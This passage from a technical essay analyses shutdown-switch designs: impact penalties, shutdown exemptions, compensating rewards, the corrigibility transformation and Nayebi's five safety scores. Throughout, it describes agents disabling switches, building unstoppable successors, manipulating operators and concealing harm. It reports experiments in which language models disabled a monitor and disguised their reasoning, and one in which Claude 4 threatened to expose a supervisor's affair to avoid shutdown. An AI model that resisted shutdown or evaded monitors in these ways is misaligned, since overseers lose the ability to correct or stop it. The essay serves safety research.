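Whether an impact penalty also discourages unstoppable successors depends on what the successors can do. If the agent builds a general-purpose helper and can set it to work on any auxiliary goal before a press, the agent's attainable utility no longer falls when the operators switch the agent off. At *p* = 0.95 the penalty for this is 1.9, the same as for disabling the switch. A machine that can only stack pallets barely affects randomly chosen auxiliary goals, so the agent will leave out the machine's stop function to save 0.01 and incur almost no penalty.

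In Holtman's factory example, an agent with only the compensating reward was indifferent between building a second assembly line that could be stopped and building one that couldn't, if both cost the same. Adding the floor made the agent choose the line that could be stopped. But Holtman notes that the floor wouldn't deter the agent from building an unstoppable line that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown goal counts finished cars.

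### The payment after bad news

The utility the agent receives at shutdown equals what it would expect if nobody pressed the button, so it gains from being shut down in exactly the cases that would have gone badly. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. Suppose the agent instead builds a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and the agent receives 10 on tails as well. It therefore prefers to build the arm, as though arranging to press the button on tails could prevent tails.

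An impact penalty partly fixes this. Building the arm gives the agent a 0.5 chance of being off when it would otherwise have stayed on, and the penalty for that is 1 at the usual weight. If heads is worth 1, watching scores 0.5 and building the arm scores 0, so the agent watches. If heads is worth 10, watching scores 5 and building the arm scores 9, so the agent builds it. The penalty works only while heads is worth less than 2, so its success again depends on the size of the task. Entry exclusion would remove even this protection, because it exempts going off from the penalty.

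The payment also weakens a damaged agent's incentive to report its fault. Under operator-only exclusion, the agent gained by reporting, because shutdown spared it the −1 for staying on. With a payment on the task, shutdown is also worth −1, because the formula counts the harm the agent would have gone on to do, so reporting and waiting have the same value. An agent that already knows it is doing harm is better off without the payment, but designers rely on a switch mainly for cases in which the agent doesn't know.

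### Interruptions while the agent is learning

Some learning methods are indifferent to interruption without an explicit compensating reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong model an interruption as temporarily forcing the agent to follow a different policy. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), their result is that certain off-policy methods still learn the policy that would be best for their reward without interruptions, provided that interruptions aren't too frequent.

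Q-learning is the usual example. It estimates an action's value by adding the immediate reward to the value of the best next action, even if the agent ends up doing something else. Suppose a robot can finish a job worth 1 from the next square, but people stop it there nine times out of ten. A method that averages over what actually happens next would value that square at about 0.1. Q-learning values it at 1, because finishing is still the best action there, so the robot doesn't learn to avoid the square. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes this as a kind of ignorance, in which the agent acts as though it will always act optimally later, and cites work by Armstrong showing that ignorance and indifference are equivalent in a certain sense.

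The result covers interruptions that override the agent's actions. If shutdown ends the episode instead, the agent loses future reward, and Q-learning can teach it to avoid shutdown. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that the approach requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent itself and the shutdown signals, so it doesn't cover an agent that can reason about either.

An impact penalty can fail if the agent's auxiliary values also ignore interruptions. If the agent learns these values by Q-learning too, and interruptions only override its actions, it will record almost no loss of ability from being interrupted. This has the same effect as compensating the agent for shutdown on both the task and the auxiliary goals, so the penalty for disabling the switch vanishes. The auxiliary values need to record shutdown as a true ending, even if the task values ignore it.

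### A free refusal and a bonus for accepting

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* replaces the compensating payment with a prediction. It changes an agent's goal in three steps:

1. The agent gains the option of refusing a shutdown or a change of goal at no cost. Every action now comes in two versions, one that refuses and one that accepts.
2. The agent predicts how well each action would serve its original goal if it refused.
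3. It receives that prediction as its immediate reward whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus for accepting. Later rewards no longer count.

If an agent can refuse shutdown without loss, preventing shutdown in any other way is wasteful, and the bonus then makes accepting better than refusing. In the running example, suppose disabling the switch lowers the score by 0.01 and the bonus is 0.1. Waiting and accepting scores 1.1, disabling the switch and accepting scores 1.09, and waiting and refusing scores 1. Hudson proves that the new goal does not reduce performance before an order arrives. An extension to successors penalizes building agents that lack this property, but it assumes that the designers can list the actions that build such agents.

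The method has the same tipping point as the payment. If disabling the switch brings a gain of 0.01, that action gets the highest score, 1.11. Hudson notes that the goal doesn't strictly discourage preventing an update when the agent loses nothing by doing so, and recommends ensuring that the agent loses at least a little by disrupting the update channel.

The first experiment extends the Safe Interruptibility gridworld. On the way to its goal, an agent crosses two tiles that each send a shutdown signal 90 per cent of the time. The agent should accept orders from only one of them, the official channel. Each tile has a button that disables it. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted the official shutdown in 89 per cent of tests with both tiles active and 92 per cent with only the official one active, about as often as the signal came. The four alternatives accepted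 it less than 10 per cent of the time. One of these could not refuse an order, but it usually used the button to disable the official tile first, in 63 and 80 per cent of tests respectively.

The results are stronger evidence that the transformed goal works than that the alternatives fail. All the agents first practised on routes that refused shutdown, and another 1,024 episodes may not have been enough to undo the habit. One alternative gave the agent 128 points for accepting shutdown, four times the reward for reaching the goal, yet the agent accepted only 9 per cent of the time. An agent that had fully learned its incentives would have sought out shutdown. In a second gridworld, where agents gathered fruit and could accept a change of goal, a large reward for accepting worked almost as well as the transformation.

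Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and they knew that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They still cheated in 92 per cent of cases. As Hudson intended, the prompt changed how the models treated oversight but not how they otherwise behaved. These results are weaker evidence about what training on such a goal would do.

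Hudson suggests AUP as a complement, since an agent that accepts every order may do serious damage before one arrives, or block an order by accident. Nobody seems to have tried combining the two, and a simple combination would fail. When refusing shutdown loses the agent nothing, the best policy for each auxiliary goal always refuses. An agent that waits would then have a value of 1 on every auxiliary goal, so disabling the switch would leave those values unchanged and carry no penalty. The designers would have to calculate the auxiliary values on the assumption that the agent accepts every order, which brings back the penalty of 1.9.

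## Can deference be ranked above the penalty instead?

Exclusion rules and compensating rewards both change how much the agent loses when operators shut it down. Designers could also leave that loss in place and give the agent a larger reward for deferring to its operators. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, develops this approach in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The agent adds up five scores, weighted so that deference and honesty count for more than the impact penalty, which counts for more than the task.

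The setting is a game between an agent and an operator, neither of whom can see the full state of the world. The agent has an action in mind. It can act without approval (which includes disabling the off-switch), propose the action and wait for a reply, or switch itself off. If it waits, the operator replies "on", and the action goes ahead, or "off", and the agent shuts down. The operator replies only when the agent asks, so the switch is more like a veto on each action than a button that works at any time.

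### The five scores

The first score, deference, is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval. Self-shutdown also scores −1, for two reasons. It takes the decision away from the operator, as acting without approval does, and Soares and colleagues ask for an agent with no incentive to cause its own shutdown. An agent that finds a fault in itself should therefore report it and wait, as it did under operator-only exclusion. But the score is the same when no operator is available to reply, so a damaged agent working alone is penalized for stopping.

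The second score covers access to the switch. It is 0 if the agent doesn't affect the chance that an "off" reply would work, and it falls to −1 as the agent raises or lowers that chance. Repairing a switch that is about to fail therefore lowers this score as much as breaking a working one, so the agent has the same reason to neglect repairs as it did under the absolute impact penalty.

Truthfulness scores +1 if everything the agent tells the operator is true and −1 otherwise. An honest mistake also scores −1, while silence counts as truthful, so an agent that is only fairly sure of something does best to report what it observed or stay silent.

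The fourth score is a version of AUP for an agent that can't see everything. The agent holds a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state of the world, and the penalty compares two beliefs:

$$U_4 \;=\; -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{b_\varnothing}[u_i] - \mathbb{E}_{b'}[u_i]\,\Big|$$

$b'$ is the agent's belief after its move and the operator's reply, and $b_\varnothing$ is the belief it would expect to have after doing nothing for one step. The $k$ auxiliary goals $u_i$ each have a value between 0 and 1. Unlike Turner and colleagues' formula, this one uses the value of the next state itself, so it measures ability only if the designers pick goals that measure ability.

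In the one-round game, the agent can't choose to do nothing. That option exists only for this comparison. Waiting was the null action in the running example, but here it is a real move that may lead to an approved action, so it can incur a penalty.

The fifth score is the value of the task, which must lie between −*B* and *B*.

### One round with numbers

The agent maximizes the sum of the five scores, each multiplied by its weight, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$. The weights must fall in that order and also satisfy three gaps:

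$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5$$

The number *c* is the smallest penalty above zero that the agent could incur. For the second gap, for example, replacing a lie with the truth raises the score from −1 to +1, a gain of $2\alpha_3$. At worst, it also adds a full impact penalty, $\alpha_4$, and takes the task from its best value to its worst, a loss of $2B\alpha_5$. Comparing the gain with these losses and dividing both sides by 2 gives the inequality.

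If *B* and *c* are both 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough. Suppose, as before, that the task and the three auxiliary goals are each worth 1 while the agent is on and 0 while it is off. The operator will reply "off" with probability 0.95 if asked, and won't intervene otherwise. The agent tells no lies. The table gives the weighted scores:

| Move | Deference | Switch | Truth | Penalty | Task | Total |
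|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act without approval | −7 | −5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −7 |
| Wait | 7 | 0 | 4 | −2.85 | 0.05 | 8.2 |
| Self-shutdown | −7 | 0 | 4 | −3 | 0 | −6 |

The agent waits even though operator shutdown now incurs almost the whole penalty. If it were certain that the operator would refuse, waiting would still score 8.

This also avoids several failures that AUP has on its own. The reward for waiting doesn't depend on how likely a press is, so the agent has no reason to dismantle the switch while a press is improbable. The reward also doesn't depend on how the auxiliary goals value the off state, so frequent restarts don't weaken it.

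However, the ranking is still a weighted sum. With these weights, an agent whose task is worth more than 17 does better by disabling the switch. In a January 2026 talk on *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi objects to earlier proposals because an unrestricted task reward can outweigh any finite penalty. The weights here are finite too, so the design depends on the limit *B*. A similar limit would have been enough for the plain impact penalty in the running example, which worked as long as the task was worth less than 2.

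Nayebi also proves that no single reward can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions in every environment if the agent may be able to overwrite its reward with a larger one. The weighted total is a single reward, so the result applies to it too unless designers can put the scores and weights where the agent can't change them. One of Nayebi's suggested auxiliary goals penalizes changing them, but that penalty would be part of the reward the agent overwrites.

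### Is the penalty really zero?

Nayebi proves that, in a single round, the best policy under these weight gaps always waits, leaves the switch as it was and tells only the truth. This policy also supposedly incurs no impact penalty. The result holds whatever the operator decides, because the proof compares only the agent's moves and messages. Nayebi takes a policy that sometimes breaks one of these rules, replaces the offending move or message, and shows that the total rises.

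In the running example, the claim about waiting is correct, but the claim about the penalty is not. If the operator says "off", the value of each of the three auxiliary goals falls from 1 to 0, and the penalty before weighting is 1. Suppose instead that the operator would have switched the agent off with probability 0.95 whether or not it asked. The baseline value of each goal is then 0.05, and the penalty is still above zero after either reply, at 0.05 for "off" and 0.95 for "on".

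The July 2025 proof in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* has a gap in the step that replaces a high-impact message with one that has no impact. It assumes that such a message exists, but none does when the operator will say "off" whatever the agent tells them. The same problem arises when the operator approves an action that breaks something, since the penalty covers the action's effects as well as the message.

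Nayebi's two main examples of auxiliary goals avoid the first problem. One measures whether shutdown is still reachable and the other whether the agent's values are unchanged, and neither has to fall when the agent is shut down. A third example, preserving the power supply, could fall if shutdown cuts the power. Choosing only goals that shutdown doesn't lower amounts to exempting shutdown from the penalty. This is safer here than with AUP alone, where the exemption left the switch unprotected, because the deference and access scores now protect it.

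Designers could instead keep the penalty for shutdown and rank deference above it. The agent would still wait for the operator's reply, but it would have a reason to choose true statements that make an "off" reply less likely.

### What approval costs

Carey objected that an agent which breaks every tie in favour of deferring has little useful autonomy. Nayebi's agent defers even more, since it waits for approval of every action. If a task takes 1,000 actions and each reply takes 30 seconds, the operator spends more than eight hours replying. Even idling needs approval if the designers list it as an action, which Nayebi's multi-round game allows. Designers could have the agent propose longer plans, but the operator would then have fewer chances to stop it.

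Soares and colleagues wanted the agent to pursue its task normally when nobody asks it to stop. In the one-round proof, the task score affects only which true message the agent sends, which is a much weaker condition. *Corrigibility Transformation* instead tries to preserve performance on the original goal until an order arrives.

The third weight gap makes even the smallest penalty outweigh anything the agent could gain from the task. If broken eggs set back any auxiliary goal, an agent that can propose doing nothing will never propose breaking eggs for an omelette. This brings back the absolute ban that a moderate penalty weight was meant to avoid.

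Uncertainty widens the required gap between the weights. An action with a 1 per cent chance of spoiling one of three auxiliary goals has a penalty of about 0.0033, so $\alpha_4$ must be more than 600 times $\alpha_5$. Nayebi suggests either rounding small penalties up to a fixed step or ignoring penalties below a threshold. Rounding up keeps the required weight manageable but makes trivial effects count for more. A threshold could permit the omelette, but it would also permit any other damage of the same size.

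The operator's approval is only as reliable as their judgement. In one of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the operator approves everything, so a perfectly obedient agent acts and the result is −2. To prove that people benefit on average, Nayebi borrows two assumptions from Carey and Everitt: the operator says "off" whenever shutdown has the higher expected value, and shutdown does no harm on average. An operator who answers hundreds of requests a day is unlikely to meet the first assumption.

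### Learned scores

In practice, designers would have to estimate the scores, and the agent would plan imperfectly. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ be the largest error in the estimated total and $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ the most that the agent's planning falls short of the best policy. For one round, Nayebi gives this bound on the chance that the agent acts without waiting, lies or incurs an impact penalty:

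$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\big(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\big)$$

The margins $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ measure how far the weights clear the three gaps, and are 1, 3 and 1 in the example. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is about 12 per cent, although the total score can range from −20 to 12. Multiplying all the weights by ten would widen the margins tenfold, but this helps only if the errors don't grow in proportion.

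The impact-penalty part of the bound has the same flaw as before. With no errors, the bound is zero, but an "off" reply can still produce a penalty.

The abstract describes the scores as learned to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the worst error in any situation. This is a much stronger requirement, because an estimate can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong in a rare case, such as an operator ordering a shutdown.

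### Many rounds

The multi-round theorem covers an agent that maximizes the discounted sum of its weighted scores. It must weigh a violation now against everything it might gain later, so Nayebi requires each margin to satisfy

$$\Delta_j \;>\; \frac{2B_{\max}\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \qquad B_{\max} = \alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5$$

The right-hand side is at least as large as the agent's gain if the total in every later round rose from the worst possible to the best.

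This condition sharply limits the discount factor. The third margin is $c\,\alpha_4 - 2B\alpha_5$, which is less than $\alpha_4$. The three weights above $\alpha_4$ are larger, so $\alpha_4$ is less than a quarter of $B_{\max}$. The condition can therefore hold only if 2γ/(1 − γ) < 1/4, or γ < 1/9. The first margin must meet the same condition, which requires a larger $\alpha_1$ and lowers the limit to 1/11. With the example's weights, the limit is 1/41.

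The version that Nayebi published in February 2026 keeps the condition. The July 2025 proof puts the limit on the discount factor γ at 1/3 in the best case, but it raises one weight at a time and leaves out how much the higher weights must then add to $B_{\max}$. At γ = 0.2, for example, the third margin would have to exceed half of $B_{\max}$, but it can't reach a quarter. The proof's remedy for larger discount factors is to clip rewards. But a cap on each round's total also caps the margins, and no such cap makes the condition hold when γ is 1/2 or more.

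An agent with a γ of 1/11 hardly plans ahead, because it values a reward one step away at 9 per cent of an immediate one and a reward three steps away at less than 0.1 per cent. Turner and colleagues used a γ of 0.996, at which the largest possible third margin is about 2,000 times too small. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for tasks that take many steps.

The condition on γ is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary, so an agent might still behave well at a higher γ. In the running example, however, the agent disables the switch once γ is high enough. Nayebi's definition gives an agent +1 for deference when it waits and 0 when it makes no move, which presumably includes being off. With the same weights, the agent earns 12 in each later round in which the operator approves its action, but only 4, for silence, in each round after a shutdown. Suppose the operator is likely to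 say "off" only in the first round. Compared with waiting, disabling the switch loses 15.2 in that round but gains an average of 7.6 in every later one, so the agent disables it when γ is above 2/3. At γ = 0.9, disabling the switch scores 101 and waiting scores 47.8.

Most of that gain comes from the deference score. The agent can keep collecting points for asking permission by staying on, even though "off" no longer works. The access score doesn't prevent this because its stepwise baseline counts the broken switch only once. Raising the weight on deference barely helps, since it raises the later rewards along with the first loss. The threshold never passes 0.68.

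Designers could fix this by giving a switched-off agent the same deference score as a waiting one. The threshold then rises to about 0.94, and larger safety weights push it closer to 1. This is a small indifference correction that compensates for deference instead of the task. Designers could also count the four safety scores only in the current round and discount only the task. Large enough weights would then work for any γ below 1, but the agent would ignore safety failures that its present action causes later.

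The other multi-round guarantees are also weak:

- **Errors:** The bound on failures is proportional to the error but grows exponentially with the number of rounds. At γ = 0.09, ten rounds multiply it by about 2.8 billion.
- **Loss of control:** Nayebi models lost oversight as a meter from 0 to 1. If no other failure occurs, the chance that it passes 0.9 within ten rounds is at most 96 per cent.
- **Benefit:** The theorem guarantees that people do at least as well as with immediate shutdown only if the agent's worst expected task value in any round is at least *B*. But *B* is the highest value allowed, so the agent would have to reach it every time, and the permitted error would then be zero.
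- **Successors:** Every successor must copy the five scores. This meets Soares and colleagues' condition by restricting what the agent can build, without giving it a reason to build safely.

### Hacked agents, groups and implementations

Someone might overwrite the five scores. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these rules. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually stops running. A program that could decide whether every such agent is safe would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

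Nayebi proposes checking a limited number of steps instead, by simulating the agent repeatedly and adding noise to protect private data. In the July 2025 proof, an agent passes the test if its estimated rate of violations is below one in four. An agent that misbehaves in a tenth of its runs would usually pass, even though the stated aim is to certify that an agent never misbehaves.

Groups of agents raise a different problem. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, cite Nayebi's design among the proposed solutions for a single agent, then show that agents which each defer when alone may not defer together. Their agents wait because they are unsure what the operator wants. If an agent's belief about an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits as long as

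$$|\mu| \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

where β measures how erratic the operator's choices are. With σ at 2 and β at 1, the agent asks about an action it expects to be worth 1.5 but goes ahead with one it expects to be worth 3. When two agents' actions simply add up in value, their willingness to wait carries over to the pair. Agrawal and colleagues found several cases in which it doesn't once the actions interact.

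This failure probably wouldn't affect Nayebi's one-round agent, whose reward for waiting is the same whatever other agents do. The impact penalty is more vulnerable to it, because what happens when one agent does nothing depends on what the others do.

Nobody seems to have published an implementation of the five scores. In July 2025, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* presented the design as implementable and suggested ways to measure each score in a language model. For example, the model's probability of stopping would measure deference, and fact-checking against retrieved documents would measure truthfulness. The published version drops those suggestions. It presents the design as a guide to what developers should learn to estimate, and says it is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

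## Would an exempted agent steer its operators?

An agent can control its off-switch without touching it, by influencing the people who decide whether to press it. It might talk them out of a planned shutdown or alarm them into shutting it down. Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Claude 4, a language model from Anthropic, had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

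That model had no impact penalty. An absolute penalty with a stepwise baseline discourages steering in both directions, and most exemptions remove at least part of this protection. But the penalty also discourages the agent from telling its operators the truth.

### Persuasion in the running example

If the operators will probably press the switch (*p* = 0.95) and the agent talks them out of it completely, the penalty is 1.9, the same as for disabling the switch. If they are unlikely to press it (*p* = 0.05) and the agent frightens them into doing so, the penalty is also 1.9, the same as for self-shutdown.

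The penalty depends on how much the agent changes the probability of a press, not on how it does so. An honest report of a fault therefore incurs the same penalty of 1.9 if it makes a press certain. So does a truthful explanation that the smoke in the corridor comes from a toaster, if it prevents a press. Silence incurs no penalty because an agent that takes the null action also says nothing.

The table lists the penalties with no exemption, with full exclusion, and with operator-only exclusion. Full exclusion drops every comparison involving an agent that is off. Operator-only exclusion drops only the penalty for a shutdown that the operators caused.

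| What the agent does | Chance of a press | No exemption | Full exclusion | Operator-only exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks the operators out of a press | 0.95 to 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Truthfully explains a false alarm | 0.95 to 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Frightens the operators into a press | 0.05 to 1 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Truthfully reports a fault | 0.05 to 1 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Says nothing | Unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |

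Full exclusion is the most dangerous of these because the task already gives the agent a motive to steer its operators. At *p* = 0.95, persuading the operators not to press the button scores 1, while waiting scores 0.05.

Operator-only exclusion removes the penalty for provoking a press, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to provoke one. With the usual task, an agent that provokes a press scores 0, while one that waits scores 0.95. The agent would need to value shutdown more than carrying on, perhaps because the designers set the reward for shutting down too high. With operator-only exclusion, it provokes a press if shutdown is worth more than 1 to it, compared with more than 3 without an exemption.

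If lasting shutdown is the null action, an agent that can't switch itself off does have a reason to get its operators to do it. The penalty is then twice the chance of staying on, so at *p* = 0.05, frightening the operators into shutting it down cuts the penalty from 1.9 to 0 and raises the agent's score from −0.95 to 0.

A separate score for truthfulness, like Nayebi's, would deter an agent from lying without penalizing honest reports, although the agent could still choose which truths to tell.

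### Turner's claim about the odds of shutdown

When proposing AUP in 2018, Turner argued that its agents would take great care not to change their likelihood of being switched off, and hoped to use this to make them seek their operators' approval. The operators would commit to leaving the switch alone until a set period ended or they saw bad behaviour. An action they disliked would then make shutdown more likely and lower the agent's attainable utilities, which would add to its penalty.

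The advance commitment is important because the agent is penalized for lowering the chance of a press as well as for raising it. If that chance were 0.05 anyway, good work that reassured the operators and cut it to 0.01 would incur a penalty of 0.08. When the chance starts at zero, it can only rise, so only disapproval incurs a penalty.

Suppose the operators have made this commitment, and the agent can take a short cut that adds 0.1 to the value of the task. The short cut does some harm that none of the auxiliary goals registers. If the operators discover it, which happens with probability *d*, they switch the agent off before it finishes. The short cut scores

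$$1.1(1-d) - 2d$$

and doing the job properly scores 1. The agent takes the short cut only if *d* is below about 3 per cent. Under operator-only exclusion, the 2*d* disappears and the limit rises to about 9 per cent, the same as for an agent with no penalty at all. Exempting operator shutdown therefore makes the agent more willing to risk disapproval.

Even without an exemption, the agent has a reason to avoid discovery instead of harm. Turner acknowledged that the agent would do small harms if it were almost certain nobody would find out. A critic of the proposal objected that the incentive depends on the operators' actual approval, which may differ from what they would think if they knew everything. An agent whose workings nobody can read might do serious damage unnoticed. Turner replied that scrutiny would probably still have some chance of catching such an agent, and that becoming opaque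 would help an agent pursue many different goals. If so, an absolute penalty should count becoming opaque as a gain in ability.

The running example supports only part of this reply. Suppose the agent has already done the harm and the operators have an even chance of discovering it. Covering it up would raise the agent's chance of staying on from 0.5 to 1. That gains 0.55 on the task but adds 1 to the AUP penalty, so the agent leaves the evidence alone. However, a short cut that was invisible from the start never changes the odds of shutdown, so it scores 1.1 with no penalty. AUP therefore favours harms that don't need covering up.

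The opposite worry is that the agent would do almost nothing, since almost every action slightly changes the chance of shutdown. If the reference paperclip in Turner's 2018 formula changed the auxiliary values by 0.001 on average and the budget allowed one impact unit, the penalty's effective weight would be 1,000. Raising the chance of shutdown by a tenth of a percentage point would then incur a penalty of 1, equal to the value of the whole task. Turner was unsure whether this was too restrictive. Operator-only exclusion would remove the paralysis in this case, but also the incentive to seek approval.

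### Influence over the exemption itself

Any exemption also gives the agent a reason to influence what the exemption covers. Yudkowsky made this point about low-impact agents that plan across several tasks. Such an agent gains if its programmers choose tasks with less impact. If they also keep a list of consequences that don't count toward its impact, it gains whenever they add to the list, perhaps by mistake. Yudkowsky concluded that designers would have to build the agent to have no preference about what its programmers put on the list.

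An exemption for shutdown is a short list of this kind, and somebody has to decide what counts as shutdown. If full exclusion covers shutdown but not pauses, an agent facing the ten-step pause described earlier could raise its score from 0.96 to 1 by persuading the operators to count pauses as shutdowns and then disabling the switch.

The impact penalty doesn't discourage this persuasion. Reclassifying a pause changes how the designers calculate the penalty but doesn't change the agent's abilities, which are all that attainable utility measures. Designers could make the definition permanent, but then they couldn't correct a bad one.

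### When agents try to control the button

In 2024, Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, proved three theorems about agents that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. In the first theorem, these actions change only the probability of a press. It applies to any agent that meets six conditions:

- **Option Set Independence:** Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
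- **Backward Induction:** It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, provided everything else is the same.
- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** If it is indifferent between two prospects, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
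- **Transitivity:** If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- **Better Chances:** It prefers one prospect to another exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of getting the first instead of the second.

If such an agent has a preference about whether the button is pressed, it reliably tries to cause or prevent a press accordingly.

The second theorem implies that a useful agent will often have one of these preferences. It requires Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Completeness means that for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts when the length is the same. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference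 in at most six of them. It therefore prefers one run to the other in at least 30.

The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence a later press. It keeps the conditions of the second theorem and adds two. The agent must care only about how well it does at each step and when a press comes (Pareto Indifference), and it must sometimes accept less now for more later (Patience). For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first will forgo those 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. Thornley's conclusion is troubling for designers because patience also helps make an agent useful.

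An exemption can prevent steering only if the resulting agent violates at least one of these conditions, although violating one doesn't guarantee safety. Thornley classifies the compensating payment, and the other rows follow from the scores in the running example.

| Design | Condition of the first theorem that it breaks | Attitude to steering |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise absolute AUP, no exemption | Indifference to manipulation | Avoids it while the penalty exceeds the gain |
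| Full exclusion | None | Prevents or causes a press, whichever it prefers |
| Operator-only exclusion | Indifference to manipulation, for preventing a press only | May cause a press it prefers |
| Lasting shutdown as the null action | None | Causes a press at weight 2, prevents one at weight 0.5 |
| Compensating payment, no penalty | Option Set Independence | Indifferent |
| Deference ranked above the penalty | Indifference to manipulation | Waits for a reply in a single round |

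AUP breaks the third condition because it penalizes the attempt. At *p* = 0.95, a history in which the agent waits and happens to stay on is worth 1, while one in which it stays on by talking the operators out of a press is worth −0.9. Full exclusion makes both worth 1, so the theorem applies again. When lasting shutdown is the null action, the penalty depends only on whether the agent is on, not on how it stayed on.

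Thornley doubts that training an agent to dislike manipulation would be enough. The dislike might be too narrow, so that an agent trained not to block the shutdown button would still use misleading arguments, make threats or build a decoy button. It might also be too weak, and give way when the agent found a larger opportunity than any in training. AUP deals better with the first problem, because its penalty covers every method that makes the agent more likely to stay on. It doesn't solve the second, because an agent whose task is worth more than 2 still talks its operators out of pressing the button.

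None of the designs in the table breaks Completeness, since each gives every outcome a score. Thornley is exploring agents that do break it, by having preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent has no reason to give anything up for a longer run. Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much performance. In one example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. Agents trained to be neutral about length choose between the short and long runs at random, however many extra coins the long run would bring. The random choice is also a drawback for the operators, because these agents will sometimes interfere with shutdown when they lose nothing by it.

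### Operators who know when to press

An agent can leave the switch alone, tell no lies and still have operators who don't know that they should press it. Carey and Everitt therefore require vigilance, which is a condition on the person as well as the agent. Let *U* be the value of the outcome to that person. They are vigilant if

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{what they know}] < \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{stop}} \mid \text{what they know}] \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{they request shutdown}$$

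Here $U_{\text{stop}}$ is the value if the agent stops. A vigilant person may also request shutdown when it isn't necessary. Someone who always requests shutdown is vigilant without knowing anything, but better information lets them stop the agent less often and still be vigilant.

Carey and Everitt show that an agent will not harm a vigilant overseer if it is obedient, meaning it always shuts down on request, and cautious, meaning shutdown does no harm on average (summarized in Carey 2024, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*). A vigilant overseer requests shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the obedient agent complies. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The agent therefore does at least as well as one that always stops, which does no harm on average because the agent is cautious.

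Caution also rules out steering without deception, in which an agent makes itself indispensable. For example, it could take over a hospital's records and manage them in a way that nobody else could. A vigilant person would then leave it on, because stopping it would be worse. AUP without an exemption penalizes this to the extent that it makes shutdown less likely.

The guarantee is limited because vigilance depends on what the person knows. An agent that is worth running on average can still hide an occasional small harm from a vigilant person. The guarantee also allows manipulation about other matters. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. The person has no reason to request shutdown as long as the total effect is good.

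Compensating rewards don't ensure vigilance either. They remove the agent's reason to influence the button press for its own sake, but the agent may still be rewarded for manipulation in other ways. A chatbot rewarded for keeping people talking might flatter them, and the flattery might also stop them noticing that they should leave. In a counterexample from Carey and Everitt, the operator should request shutdown half the time, and manipulation makes them miss half of those occasions. The agent also gets a small reward for manipulating, so it does so under both utility indifference and causal indifference.

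An impact penalty would discourage this manipulation. It lowers the chance of a request from 0.5 to 0.25, which would incur a penalty of 0.5 in the running example. With a compensating reward on the task, the agent would manipulate only if the flattery itself earned more than 0.5. Full exclusion would remove the penalty and leave the agent free to flatter.

But the penalty also works against vigilance, because operators need information and the agent isn't penalized for staying silent. If they don't know about a fault, an agent without an exemption has a reason to keep it from them. Operator-only exclusion removes the penalty for warning them but still penalizes a truthful all-clear. This errs on the safe side, since vigilance allows unnecessary requests, but operators would lose a good deal of work to false alarms that the agent could have explained.

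Carey and Everitt acknowledge that vigilance is hard to build into an agent, because its definition includes what the person really values. If designers could write those values down, they would have much less need for a switch. Carey and Everitt suggest indirect methods, such as having AI advisers debate a plan, training the agent to describe the consequences of its plans, and using interpretability tools to detect lies.

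### Should an agent ever invite a press?

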